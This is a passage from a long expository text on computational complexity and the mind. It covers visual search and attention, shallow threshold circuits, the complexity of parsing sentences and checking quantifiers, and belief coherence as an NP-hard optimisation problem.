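| attention to ten regions | 50,000 |
| attention to one feature | 12,500 |

The visual cortex does have layers, local regions and specialised maps. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had described the layers and regions in the 1960s, so Tsotsos already knew about those two features when he explained them. His work on attention made riskier predictions. A neuron near the top of a pyramid responds to a large area that may contain several objects, so their signals mix. He proposed that attention solves this by sending signals back down the pyramid to suppress whatever surrounds the chosen object. He therefore predicted that there would be a zone of suppression around an attended spot, and that attention would affect higher areas before lower ones. He reports that experiments from the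 late 1990s onwards supported both predictions. These results support his model of attention, but the model could be right even if unbounded search were easy.

### Kube's objection

In 1990 Tsotsos wrote that unbounded search inherently takes time exponential in the number of pixels. The computer scientist Paul Kube disagreed in a commentary that year and again in a longer one, *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete* (1991).

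The proof of NP-completeness translates the knapsack problem into a problem about images. In the knapsack problem, the task is to pack items worth at least a given amount into a bag of limited capacity. A pixel's correlation plays the part of an item's value, and its difference plays the part of the item's size. A well-known method solves knapsack problems quickly when the sizes are small numbers, and Kube applied it to pixels:

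1. Take the pixels one at a time, in any order.
2. For each possible total difference, record the highest correlation that the pixels so far can achieve within that total.
3. For each new pixel, compare the best result without it to the best result with it, and keep the better one.

For the noisy Y, with total differences from 0 to 5, this means filling in a table of 150 entries instead of checking 34 million selections of pixels. With 100 pixels and 256 levels of brightness, the total difference can't exceed 25,500, so the table has about 2.6 million entries. The table would have as many columns as there are selections only if each pixel had about $10^{28}$ levels of brightness, and neurons are too noisy to tell that many levels apart. Unbounded search is therefore in P when brightness has a realistic number of levels, and is NP-complete only with brightness values that are not biologically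 plausible.

Rensink's version of the proof has the same weakness in another form. It uses only the values 0 and 1, but each pixel needs as many separate measurements as the sum of the largest value and the largest size in the knapsack. Knapsack problems are hard only when these numbers have many digits. A 30-digit number would require about $10^{30}$ measurements per pixel, too many to write down in polynomial time. The proof works if a single measurement can be an enormous number, but Kube attacked that assumption.

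In *Is complexity theory appropriate for analyzing biological systems?*, Tsotsos (1991) conceded that his statement had swept "much under the rug" for the sake of readers who were not computer scientists. Van Rooij sides with Kube and notes that Kube's algorithm shows the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, with the number of brightness levels as a parameter.

The main reply in the 2017 review is that such algorithms are valid but don't help, because they rely on steps with no biological counterpart and their running times don't match people's. Tsotsos admits that this is a non-standard use of complexity theory. An NP-hardness proof applies to every algorithm, but the claim that no brain-like algorithm is fast depends on knowing which algorithms a brain could run.

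Compact regions reduce the number of candidates for 100 locations from $10^{30}$ to about 1,000, but checking up to 100 pixels in each takes 100,000 operations, only about 25 times fewer than Kube's method. On the same rough count, this advantage disappears in images of more than 65,000 pixels. The brain can also check compact regions all at once, whereas Kube's method, as he described it, goes through the pixels in sequence. A parallel version could work on halves of the picture separately and merge the results, but for 100 pixels the merging would take roughly 300 million comparisons.

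### No green elephants

Another commentary on the 1990 article, by R. M. Siegel, was titled "Is it really that complex? After all, there are no green elephants". The title's point is that the world is regular. Elephants are grey and the parts of an object are usually next to one another, so a visual system never receives most possible images and does not have to process them.

Van Rooij lists Siegel among researchers who infer that people perform intractable tasks and conclude that tractability can't constrain theories of the mind. She gives the usual reply, that the theorist must have described the task wrongly or chosen the wrong criterion of tractability. Tsotsos also thinks the brain is solving a different problem from the one in his proof. According to a second theorem in his 1989 paper, simple knowledge of the task makes search linear. His 2017 review explains that this knowledge can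 be as specific as the target's size or as general as the statistical regularities of scenes. Tsotsos and Siegel therefore agree about what makes everyday vision feasible.

Tsotsos took his proof as the strongest possible evidence against purely bottom-up theories of vision in its full generality. In these theories, processing runs from the image upwards without guidance from knowledge or goals. But evolution and learning can build regularities into a visual system's wiring, which can let it work from the bottom up without meeting the hard cases. Marr, whose theory was the target, had also limited it to the first 160 milliseconds of processing and to images in which objects clearly stand out from the background, so the proof does not apply to it.

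Some artificial neural networks classify photographs in a single pass from input to output. They are an example of wired-in regularities, since training on many images sets their connections. Tsotsos acknowledged their success in 2017, but objected that categorising an image is only a small part of what people use vision for.

### A hundred steps in a row

A computation in P may still be too slow for tasks as quick as recognition. If a neuron takes about five milliseconds to combine its inputs and fire, half a second allows about 100 steps in a row. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard concluded in 1982 that people carry out complex behaviours in fewer than 100 such steps. Looking at a million pixels one after another at this speed would take 83 minutes, even though the running time grows only linearly with the number of pixels.

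Some psychologists think polynomial time is too generous for a different reason. Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt wrote that cognitive tasks seem excessively complicated if the number of steps grows faster than $n^2$. Van Rooij replied that an exponential algorithm with a small parameter can be quicker than a polynomial one. Both sides were counting total work, but the hundred-step limit applies only to steps that have to wait for earlier ones, so it allows a great deal of work as long as most of it happens at the same time.

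Circuits are a natural way to describe such a computation. In a threshold circuit, each gate adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. The gate is a simplified neuron, much like the units of McCulloch and Pitts. The depth of the circuit is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through, so Feldman and Ballard's limit restricts the depth to about 100.

Two layers of threshold gates are enough to search for a known target. Suppose each item has yes/no features such as red, vertical and moving. In the first layer, a gate at each location gives a weight of +1 to every feature the target has and −1 to every feature it lacks, and its threshold is the number of features the target has. It outputs 1 only for an exact match. In the second layer, a single gate with a threshold of 1 outputs 1 if any location matched, so more locations require more gates but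 no extra layers.

The depth limit therefore does not explain why people slow down when they look for a combination of features. A shortage of detectors is a more likely reason. Twenty features have about a million combinations, so a permanent detector for each combination at each of 100 locations would take about 105 million gates. Separate maps for the 20 features take 2,000 gates, but the visual system must then combine the maps for each item. In Tsotsos's theory, attention does this one item at a time.

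Shallow threshold circuits can also do tasks that look sequential, such as determining whether an input contains an odd or even number of 1s. A device can do this by reading the 1s one by one, but a two-layer threshold circuit processes the whole input at once. Its first layer has a gate that detects at least one 1, another that detects at least two, and so on. The second layer alternately adds and subtracts these outputs, giving 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, five 1s give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Threshold circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can also multiply numbers and sort lists.

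### What theorists can prove about shallow circuits

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when the number of gates grows polynomially with the input size and the depth stays fixed. It is a rough model of a neural network with a fixed number of layers. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ excludes much. According to a 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity, theorists can't even rule out that such circuits solve everything in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

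Results in 2026 improved the known lower bounds only slightly. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) found the first function that provably needs more than about $n^2$ gates in a threshold circuit of depth two. Their bound is close to $n^{2.5}$, but the function takes exponential time to compute even with instant answers to NP problems. In August, Nag (2026) proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* that another such function needs nearly $n^3$ connections at depth two.

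The proven limits are weaker for deeper circuits. Deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s takes at least about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ connections at depth $d$, where $c$ is about 2.41. Ignoring constant factors, a million inputs need at least 11 million connections at depth two and 1.2 million at depth five, while the brain has about $10^{15}$. According to *TC0 wires*, a page on open problems last checked in August 2026, proving a bound of this form for every $c$ above 1, for a suitably hard function, would show that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which was still an open question. NC¹ is a class of problems within P whose circuits may grow deeper as the input grows, but only logarithmically.

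Depth is therefore a tighter bound than P only if some widely held conjectures are true. To use it against a proposed theory, a theorist has to argue as with NP-hardness, by showing that the function is among the hardest in P and assuming that those functions have no shallow circuits of reasonable size. The limit on size is necessary because a circuit of depth two with one gate for every possible image can compute any yes/no function of images by acting as a lookup table.

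### Looking again

Connections in the brain also run backwards and sideways, so signals can pass through the same neurons many times. A network that runs for 100 steps can do what a circuit with 100 layers does without needing new neurons for each layer. Reusing neurons does not increase the number of steps that fit in half a second, but a person who can keep looking has more steps available, about 400 in two seconds.

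Tsotsos distinguishes visual tasks that need only a single pass from the eye up through the visual areas, which takes about 150 milliseconds, or 30 steps. In 2014 Leyla Isik and colleagues found that activity in people's brains carried information about an object regardless of its size after about 125 milliseconds, and regardless of its position after about 150, so a single pass is probably enough to produce this information. In another study, when displays contained three objects, attention to one of them brought neural activity back towards the pattern for that object alone.

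In Tsotsos's model, finding a target takes a pass up the pyramid, a pass back down to suppress the surroundings, and another pass up. If the object is the wrong one, the cycle repeats. Searching for a combination of features may take many cycles, and the number of steps then grows with the number of items, so a circuit of fixed depth cannot search in the same way. The hundred-step limit therefore applies to recognition at a glance. A longer search is subject to the ordinary limits on running time, and its speed depends on how many items each cycle can rule out.

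## Parsing sentences and checking whether they are true

A listener hears each word once, so when a word depends on an earlier one, as a verb depends on its subject, the listener has to remember the earlier word until the later one arrives. The grammar of a language therefore determines what kind of memory its speakers need. Checking whether a sentence is true takes further computation, which can be much harder than working out its grammar.

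### Nested clauses

In the 1950s the American linguist Noam Chomsky began to classify grammars by their power. Each level of his hierarchy corresponds to a machine with a particular kind of memory.

| Grammar | Matching machine | Pattern that needs this level |
|---|---|---|
| finite-state | finite automaton, with a fixed number of states | any number of a's, then any number of b's |
| context-free | pushdown automaton, with a stack | equal runs of a's and b's |
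| context-sensitive | Turing machine that may guess, using only the squares the input occupies | equal runs of a's, b's and c's |
| unrestricted | Turing machine | anything else a machine can recognise |

English seems to need more than the lowest level because its clauses can nest:

- The mouse died.
- The mouse the cat bit died.
- The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died.

In "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", each extra noun needs its own verb, and the verbs come in reverse order. Writing a for a noun and b for a verb gives the pattern $a^n b^n$, which is context-free but not finite-state (Pratt-Hartmann 2009, *Computational Complexity in Natural Language*). A pushdown automaton can store the nouns on a stack as they arrive. When it reaches "chased", "dog" is on top. Removing "dog" exposes "cat", which goes with "bit", and removing "cat" exposes "mouse", which goes with "died".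 *The linguistic relevance of MCFLs* describes this sort of nesting as the characteristic dependency of context-free languages.

Most people lose track at the third sentence, whereas a pushdown automaton could handle thirty nested clauses. People are limited here by how much they can remember, which the hierarchy does not measure. This limit does not show that English speakers are finite automata with room for two or three nouns. As with the earlier objection that brains are finite, the answer is that a reader with a pencil can work through sentences too deeply nested to follow by ear.

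### Crossed clauses in Swiss German

Linguists long disagreed about whether any human language needs more than a context-free grammar. In 1982 Gerald Gazdar and Geoffrey Pullum reviewed the published arguments that some do and found fault with all of them. Shieber's *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language* (1985) then offered a stronger argument based on Swiss German.

The clause "mer d'chind em Hans es huus lönd hälfe aastriiche" means "we let the children help Hans paint the house". Three nouns and then three verbs follow "mer" ("we"). The first noun goes with the first verb, the second with the second, and the third with the third.

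| Noun | Case of the noun | Its verb | Case the verb requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| d'chind (the children) | accusative | lönd (let) | accusative |
| em Hans (Hans) | dative | hälfe (help) | dative |
| es huus (the house) | accusative | aastriiche (paint) | accusative |

The accusative "de Hans" would make the clause ungrammatical because "hälfe" requires a dative. Dutch has the same crossed order but doesn't mark case on its nouns, so a listener who checks only the string of words has to match the number of nouns to the number of verbs, which a stack can do.

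Shieber's proof has four steps:

1. Consider only clauses in which every "d'chind" comes first, followed by every "em Hans", then a fixed phrase, then every verb meaning "let", then every verb meaning "help", and finally "paint".
2. Such a clause is grammatical only if there are as many "let" verbs as "d'chind" and as many "help" verbs as "em Hans". The pattern is therefore $a^m b^n c^m d^n$.
3. No pushdown automaton can recognise this pattern. When the verbs begin, the record of each "em Hans" lies on top of the record of each "d'chind". The machine needs the lower record first, and can reach it only by discarding the upper one.
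4. Picking out clauses of a fixed shape takes only a finite automaton, and a pushdown automaton can do it alongside its other work. So if some pushdown automaton recognised Swiss German, another would recognise this pattern.

Shieber interviewed four speakers of the Zürich dialect separately and asked them to judge 62 clauses in shuffled order. They agreed on the vast majority. He admitted that this was not a controlled experiment, and that judgments weaken when clauses are nested much more than three levels deep. If there were a fixed limit on how many times clauses could cross, even a hundred, the language would be context-free after all. Shieber replied that the same reasoning would make every human language finite, and that accepting it would mean giving up the study of grammar.

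That reply is fair to linguists, but it means the proof is about the rules speakers follow, extended beyond any sentence they will say. Chris Culy independently reached the same conclusion in 1985 from the vocabulary of Bambara, a West African language.

### A little more than a stack

The next level of the hierarchy, the context-sensitive languages, is far more powerful than Swiss German requires, and some of these languages are as hard to recognise as anything in PSPACE. In 1985 the computer scientist Aravind Joshi proposed an intermediate class, the mildly context-sensitive languages. They allow only limited kinds of crossing, can be parsed in polynomial time, and have sentences that grow steadily in length. The last condition excludes a language whose only sentence lengths are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 words and so on, because the gaps between lengths keep growing.

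Joshi's own candidate was tree-adjoining grammar, which builds sentences from small trees. It can also cut a tree open and insert another, which adds words on both sides of the cut. One insertion can add words in four places, so these grammars can produce equal-length runs of a's, b's, c's and d's.

Linguists took the class seriously partly because independently developed formalisms kept leading to it. Kanazawa (2009), in *The Convergence of Well-Nested Mildly Context-Sensitive Grammar Formalisms*, describes how four of them turned out to define the same languages. Similar convergence supports the Church–Turing thesis, but this class is much smaller, and the evidence for it depends on data from real languages. Some constructions seem to need slightly more than tree-adjoining grammar, so linguists have also proposed somewhat stronger formalisms.

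Parsing in polynomial time can still be slow. According to Pratt-Hartmann, the standard algorithms take time proportional to $n^3$ for a context-free grammar and $n^6$ for a tree-adjoining grammar, where $n$ is the number of words. For a 20-word sentence, $n^3$ is 8,000 and $n^6$ is 64 million, before multiplying by a factor for the size of the grammar. These are worst cases, and Shieber pointed out that the Swiss German construction can be parsed in linear time. Szymanik and Verbrugge (2018), in *Tractability and the computational mind*, list tree-adjoining grammars among the formalisms that lead to intractable problems, but the recognition problem for these grammars can be solved in time proportional to $n^6$, so it is in P.

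### Grammars that are NP-hard

Edward Barton, Robert Berwick and Eric Ristad argued in their 1987 book *Computational Complexity and Natural Language* that several respected theories of grammar make parsing NP-hard, even where the languages are simple.

Ristad (1985), in *GPSG-Recognition Is NP-Hard*, showed that recognizing sentences in generalized phrase structure grammar is NP-hard if the grammar counts as part of the input. The theory's supporters had argued that parsing must be fast because the theory describes only context-free languages. But the standard parsing time for those languages is proportional to $m n^3$, where $m$ is the number of rules and $n$ is the length of the sentence. The theory includes "metarules", which generate further rules, so a short grammar can expand into an enormous one.

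Pratt-Hartmann distinguishes recognising the sentences of one fixed language from the problem in which both the grammar and the sentence are inputs. The two problems can differ greatly in complexity. Lambek grammars describe exactly the context-free languages, so each one has a polynomial-time recognition algorithm, but deciding whether an arbitrary Lambek grammar generates an arbitrary sentence is NP-complete.

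English speakers use much the same grammar from one sentence to the next, so the NP-hardness of the general problem does not imply that parsing time grows exponentially with the length of an English sentence. It does show that a context-free grammar does not guarantee fast parsing, since a billion hidden rules would make even a short sentence slow to parse.

*Computational Consequences of Agreement and Ambiguity in Natural Language* compares parsing to the satisfiability problem. A word such as "fish", which may be a noun or a verb, is like a variable that may be true or false. A verb must agree with its subject however far apart they are, just as a variable must have the same value in every condition that mentions it. If there is no limit on the amount of agreement and ambiguity, choosing the parts of speech can be as hard as finding values for the variables that satisfy every condition.

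Barton found a similar difficulty in the structure of single words. In Turkish, the plural of "ev" (house) is "evler" but the plural of "at" (horse) is "atlar", because the vowel of the ending has to harmonise with the vowel before it. Harmony carries a choice through a word as a variable carries its value through a formula. Barton proved that with enough separate harmony processes, analysing words with a popular computer model of word structure becomes NP-hard. Since people analyse words easily, he concluded that the model was too permissive.

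Defenders of the model replied that no known language seems to have more than about two harmony processes. This amounts to a claim of fixed-parameter tractability, and a good one, because researchers can count a language's harmony processes without knowing how easily its speakers understand words. *The complexity of phonology* rejects the NP-hardness arguments more broadly, claiming that asymptotic analysis rests on premises that are not true of sound systems.

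Ristad (1990) made the boldest claim, arguing in *Computational Structure of Human Language* that human language as a whole is NP-complete. One of his arguments concerned pronouns. In "he saw him", the two pronouns can't refer to the same man. Suppose a long sentence contains many pronouns, rules of this kind prevent certain pairs from referring to the same person, and only three people are available to refer to. Finding a consistent interpretation is then like colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, which is an NP-complete problem.

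Ordinary pronouns, however, produce only very simple networks. To build every possible network, Ristad needed an unlimited number of grammatical features such as gender and case. He cited the *Guinness Book of World Records* on the large number of cases in Tabassaran, a Caucasian language, but that number is finite.

Ristad's 1993 book starts with this argument but later refutes it and replaces it with one that encodes 3-SAT in sentences with missing verb phrases. One of these sentences begins "True met him, who he expected him to want him framed". The encoding relies on judgments such as that "him" can't refer to Romeo in "Romeo wanted Rosaline to love him before wanting himself to". In a 1995 review of the book, also titled *The Language Complexity Game*, Manaster Ramer reported that several linguists who are native speakers had flatly rejected the observation behind these judgments, and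 that Ristad never gave a complete example of the sentences he needed.

The feeling of difficulty is also risky evidence of computational complexity. Berwick offered "he wanted him to introduce him to him" as an example of NP-hardness, but Manaster Ramer pointed out that the sentence, though confusing, belongs to the computationally easy kind. Szymanik and Verbrugge suggest that pronouns may be hard only when some parameter is large, and that this parameter stays small in real speech. That seems the most likely resolution, though they knew of nobody who had worked it out.

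### Quantifiers as small machines

Checking whether a sentence is true can be hard even for a listener who understands it. In 1986 the Dutch logician Johan van Benthem suggested treating words such as "all" and "most" as procedures. A machine inspects the objects one at a time and ends in an accepting state if the sentence is true.

| Sentence | Machine | What the machine keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
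| All the dots are blue | finite automaton, 2 states | whether a dot of another colour has appeared |
| At least three dots are blue | finite automaton, 4 states | whether it has seen no, one, two, or three or more blue dots |
| An even number of dots are blue | finite automaton, 2 states | whether the count so far is odd or even |
| More than half the dots are blue | pushdown automaton | how far one colour is ahead |

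For example, a display might have 15 dots, each blue (B) or red (R). The pushdown automaton adds a dot to the stack if the stack is empty or already holds dots of that colour. Otherwise it removes one dot from the stack, so red and blue dots cancel in pairs.

| Dot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
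| Colour | B | B | R | B | R | R | R | B | B | R | B | B | R | B | R |
| Stack | B | BB | B | BB | B | – | R | – | B | – | B | BB | B | BB | B |

There are 8 blue dots and 7 others, so one blue dot is left over and the sentence is true. The same rules would work for 15,000 dots, but the stack might have to hold thousands of them. A finite automaton can't do this for displays of every size, for the same reason it can't match brackets at every depth.

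For a display that always has 15 dots, though, "more than half" is equivalent to "at least eight", which a finite automaton with nine states can check without keeping track of the red dots. So experiments that test whether people use the stack-like procedure have to rule out this shortcut.

### What the experiments measured

The neuroscientist Corey McMillan and colleagues used fMRI to scan people as they checked whether sentences with different quantifiers were true. In Isaac and colleagues' summary, every kind of quantifier engaged the right inferior parietal cortex, which is associated with number. Only proportional quantifiers such as "more than half" also engaged the prefrontal cortex, which is associated with working memory. Later studies of patients with localised brain degeneration were consistent with these findings.

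Jakub Szymanik and the psychologist Marcin Zajenkowski measured how long people took to decide whether sentences with different quantifiers were true. Sentences with "some" and "every" were the quickest to judge. Those with "more than $k$" and "fewer than $k$" took longer as $k$ increased, and those with "more than half" and "less than half" took the longest. In further experiments, participants did a second task at the same time, and proportional quantifiers such as "more than half" used more working memory than the others. Zajenkowski and colleagues also compared patients with schizophrenia to healthy people. The patients were generally slower but less accurate only on proportional quantifiers, which fits with the weaker control of memory and attention in schizophrenia.

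Researchers have disagreed about which theory the scans support. McMillan's group had divided quantifiers according to whether first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", can define them. Szymanik objected that this is the wrong boundary for a claim about memory. Van Benthem had proved that first-order logic can define exactly those quantifiers that a finite automaton can check without cycles, that is, without returning to a state it has left. An automaton for "an even number of" has to cycle between two states, so first-order logic can't define the quantifier, but the automaton needs no stack. An experiment that groups this quantifier with "more than half" can't show whether the extra brain activity comes from memory or from something else about the logic.

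The reaction times are weaker evidence than they look, because people who simply kept looking until they were sure would produce much the same ranking. A single blue dot establishes that some dots are blue, and six establish that more than five are. For larger numbers people have to look at more dots, whatever states their minds go through, and an automaton with more states is no slower per dot. The memory experiments are more convincing, because inspecting more dots does not by itself explain why a competing memory load should hurt proportional quantifiers in particular.

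The cleanest comparison would be between "at least eight" and "more than half" on the same 15 dots, because the two are true of exactly the same displays and require checking the same number of dots. If people took longer to judge "more than half", that would suggest they are not using the nine-state shortcut. Szymanik and Verbrugge observe that participants usually don't realise how many objects a display contains, and often seem to develop strategies that would work for any number.

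The brain need not contain a stack, though. A person could count the blue dots, count the red ones and compare the totals, which also takes memory. Isaac and colleagues report that people recognise up to three or four objects immediately and count up to about 15, taking longer for each additional object. Beyond that they estimate, which takes the same time regardless of number but leads to many more errors. So people shown 50 dots probably judge "more than half" by estimating, which no exact automaton describes. The automaton gives the minimum memory needed for an exact answer when displays can be any size.

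All of these quantifiers are in P, so P-Cognition can't explain why "more than half" is harder than "every".

### Sentences that are hard to check

Some everyday sentences do go beyond P. "Most of them know each other" can mean that more than half of the people form a group in which everyone knows everyone else. Checking this requires finding such a group, which is the same as the earlier problem of finding a group of people who are all friends with each other on Facebook.

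Requiring the group to be a majority doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose we want to know whether three people in a club of ten all know one another. We add five newcomers who know everybody. If three members do all know one another, they and the newcomers form a group of eight out of 15, a majority. Conversely, any group of eight mutual acquaintances includes at most five newcomers, so it contains at least three original members. A fast method for checking "most of them know each other" could therefore also be used to check for smaller groups. To check for a group larger than a bare majority, we add strangers who know nobody until that size is a bare majority.

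Similar sentences are much easier to check. With 15 people, "all of them know each other" means checking 105 pairs, and "at least three of them know each other" means checking at most 455 groups of three. For "most of them know each other", there are 6,435 groups of eight, and with 30 people there are about 145 million groups of 16. The shortcut from the pizza menu also works here if two strangers are treated like two clashing toppings. It reduces the 145 million groups to about 16,000 cases, which is still too many to go through in conversation.

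Sentences of this form also have weaker readings. "Boston pitchers were sitting alongside each other" does not imply that every pitcher sat next to every other, and a quick look along the bench is enough to check whether the sentence is true. Szymanik conjectured that listeners tend to choose the reading that is easier to compute.

Fabian Schlotterbeck and Oliver Bott tested this idea in 2013 with sentences such as "most of the dots are directly connected to each other". In one experiment, people completed pictures to fit the sentences, and the results suggested that they sometimes adopt the intractable reading. In another, people judged whether finished pictures fitted the sentences, and the task soon exceeded their abilities unless a simple shortcut was available.

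So the conjecture seems too strong as a claim about understanding, because people can apparently mean something they can't check. It holds up better as a claim about checking, and Szymanik and Verbrugge cite the study as evidence that the boundary between tractable and intractable quantifier constructions predicts difficulty. However, "most" makes people search for a group and "all" doesn't, so the results could also be explained by people finding it harder to search, even when the search is small enough to be quick for a computer.

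People can also accept such a sentence without checking it, and often do so by inference. Someone who hears that the guests all went to the same small school can infer that most of them know each other. Szymanik uses such inferences to explain how intractable sentences can be useful in ordinary conversation.

Deciding whether several sentences could all be true together is harder still for some parts of English. Isaac and colleagues cite Pratt-Hartmann's proof that this problem is in P for simple sentences such as "every artist is a beekeeper" and "some beekeeper is not a chemist". It becomes NP-complete when relative clauses are allowed, and no algorithm can decide it once pronouns may refer freely. Camilo Thorne found that people use the more complex of these parts of English less often. Speakers may be avoiding hard reasoning, but the complex parts also need longer sentences, which would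 be rarer anyway.

### From a logic to a limit on thought

In 1974 the computer scientist Ronald Fagin proved that NP contains exactly the properties that existential second-order logic can express. Roughly, this logic is first-order logic plus the ability to begin a statement with "there is a set of objects such that". The strong reading of "most of them know each other" has this form, because it means that there is a set of people that includes more than half of the group and whose members all know one another. Szymanik has proposed that this logic can express the meanings of all everyday sentences. That would make NP the limit for everyday meanings, which is higher than the limit of P in the P-Cognition thesis.

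Pantsar (2020), in *Descriptive Complexity, Computational Tractability, and the Logical and Cognitive Foundations of Mathematics*, objects to inferring any such limit from the complexity of a logic. Mathematics often uses second-order logic because first-order logic can't, for instance, distinguish the infinity of the whole numbers from the larger infinity of the real numbers. Under a strict P-Cognition thesis, the logic mathematicians need would be too complex for their minds. Pantsar calls this a pseudo-problem.

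One is the size of the inputs, as in the objection about short menus, since nobody reads a formula that would take years to get through. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, which computers have tested for even numbers up to $4 \times 10^{18}$. He writes that printing the largest of these numbers would take a thousand trillion pages, but it has 19 digits and fits on one line. The full list of cases would be too long for anyone to read. His general point still holds, as the shortcut for 30 acquaintances shows, because whether a person can check the sentence depends on how many people are in the room.

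The other reason not to treat P as the limit of human cognition is that complexity classes are based on the best possible algorithm, while people use diagrams, rearrange symbols on paper and follow methods they learned at school. This difference can show that an easy function is hard for people, but not that a hard function is easy for them, because, as Pantsar notes, a human method can't outperform an optimal algorithm. The argument against treating P as the limit therefore rests almost entirely on the size of the inputs.

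We also learn very little about how long a sentence takes to check from the fact that it needs a stronger logic. The complexity of a logic is that of the hardest property it can express, and most of what people say with it may be far easier to check. For example, first-order logic cannot express "more than half", but one pass through the dots with a stack is enough to check it.

Szymanik and Verbrugge defend the assumption of unlimited inputs, arguing that people can understand indefinitely many new sentences and that any particular cut-off would be arbitrary. Their argument supports defining the ability without a cut-off, but it gives no reason to expect people to have trouble with a particular sentence about 15 people. Pantsar accepts complexity classes as rough guidelines and proposes measuring tasks by the algorithms that are best for humans. For mental arithmetic, he and Stefan Buijsman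 have suggested a measure that includes features that affect how quickly people answer, such as whether a sum includes a zero.

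## Revising beliefs by coherence and by Bayes' rule

A listener who understands a sentence still has to decide whether to believe it, and the decision usually depends on the listener's other beliefs. Cognitive science has two leading theories of how people decide. In the coherence theory, people accept whichever set of beliefs fits together best. In the Bayesian theory, they give each belief a probability and use Bayes' rule to revise it given new evidence. Both theories are computationally intractable in their general form. Their defenders usually reply that people approximate the ideal answer, use rules of thumb, or only behave as if they had worked the answer out.

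### The most coherent set of beliefs

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turned the vague idea that beliefs "fit together" into a mathematical problem. Some pairs of propositions support each other and others conflict, and each of these links has a weight. A person satisfies a supporting link by accepting both propositions or rejecting both, and satisfies a conflict by accepting one and rejecting the other. The problem is to choose which propositions to accept and which to reject so that the total weight of the satisfied links is as large as possible.

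Many of the links come from explanations. In Thagard's *Explanatory coherence*, a hypothesis coheres with the propositions it explains, and two hypotheses conflict if they contradict each other or are rival explanations of the same evidence. Suppose Sam has sent Maya a message and is considering five propositions: Maya has not replied, she is angry, she took offence at a joke on Friday, her phone is broken, and the phone got soaked in Friday's rain.

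| Pair | Relation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| angry, no reply | support (anger would explain the silence) | 4 |
| broken phone, no reply | support (a broken phone would explain it too) | 5 |
| joke, angry | support | 3 |
| rain, broken phone | support | 3 |
| angry, broken phone | conflict (rival explanations) | 6 |

The weights add up to 21, but Sam can't satisfy every link. Accepting both explanations violates the conflict between them, and accepting only one breaks the link between the other and the silence. With five propositions there are $2^5 = 32$ possible divisions. These are the three best of those that accept "no reply":

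| Accepted | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no reply, broken phone, rain | angry, joke | 17 |
| no reply, angry, joke | broken phone, rain | 16 |
| all five | none | 15 |

Swapping the accepted and rejected propositions never changes the score, so Sam could also score 17 by denying that Maya hasn't replied. Thagard's theory avoids this by giving propositions that describe observations some acceptability of their own.

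Sam can check 32 divisions on paper. Fifty propositions can be divided in about $10^{15}$ ways, far too many for anyone to check, and each of us has thousands or millions of beliefs. The theory also has a wide scope. Thagard and Verbeurgt list about a dozen kinds of coherence problem, from recognising words to forming an impression of a nun who belongs to the Mafia. *Explanatory Coherence and Belief Revision in Naïve Physics* (Ranney and Thagard, 1988) applied the theory to people's ideas about physics, and *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* (Byrne, 1995) applied it to a juror's decision.

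### How near to the best answer

If the links are all conflicts of equal weight, maximising coherence means dividing the network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. This problem, called Max-Cut, is NP-hard. Since it is a special case of the coherence problem, that problem is NP-hard too. The coherence problem is hard only when the links can't all hold at once. When they can, Sam need only accept one proposition and follow the links, since each link determines whether to accept the next proposition.

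Approximate answers are easier to find. Accepting or rejecting each proposition by coin toss satisfies half the total weight on average. In 1994 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method for Max-Cut. It first solves an easier problem, in which each proposition is an arrow that can point in any direction in a space of many dimensions. Two conflicting propositions whose arrows are an angle $\theta$ apart earn a score of $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, which is 1 if the arrows point in opposite directions. The method then cuts the space in half at random through its centre and accepts every proposition whose arrow falls on one side.

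The slice separates two arrows at angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$. The least favourable angle is about 134 degrees, where the pair contributes 0.847 to the total in the easier problem but the slice separates it with probability only 0.744, a ratio of 0.878. The best total in the easier problem is at least as high as the best true score, so the method achieves, on average, at least 0.878 of the best true score. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the same guarantee holds for coherence.

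Until October 2026 nobody knew whether a cleverer method could do better. The answer depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each point of a network gets one of several colours, and a rule on each link determines the colour at one end from the colour at the other. Sam's problem is a unique game with two colours, "accepted" and "rejected". The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold at once from one in which at most 1 per cent can, and likewise for any percentages closer to 100 and 0. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it as the claim that some such problems are extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

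Theorists had already shown that the conjecture would make it NP-hard to guarantee more than 0.878 of the optimum for Max-Cut. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, with a version in Lean. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the release also includes proofs for Max-Cut and related problems that do not use the conjecture. Since Max-Cut is a special case of coherence, 0.878 is also the best guarantee that a polynomial-time method can give for coherence, unless P = NP.

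The 88 per cent limit applies to guarantees, which must hold even for the worst networks, so people may still find beliefs that are more than 88 per cent as coherent as the best. On the examples that Thagard and Verbeurgt tried, three efficient methods gave the same answers except where two answers tied.

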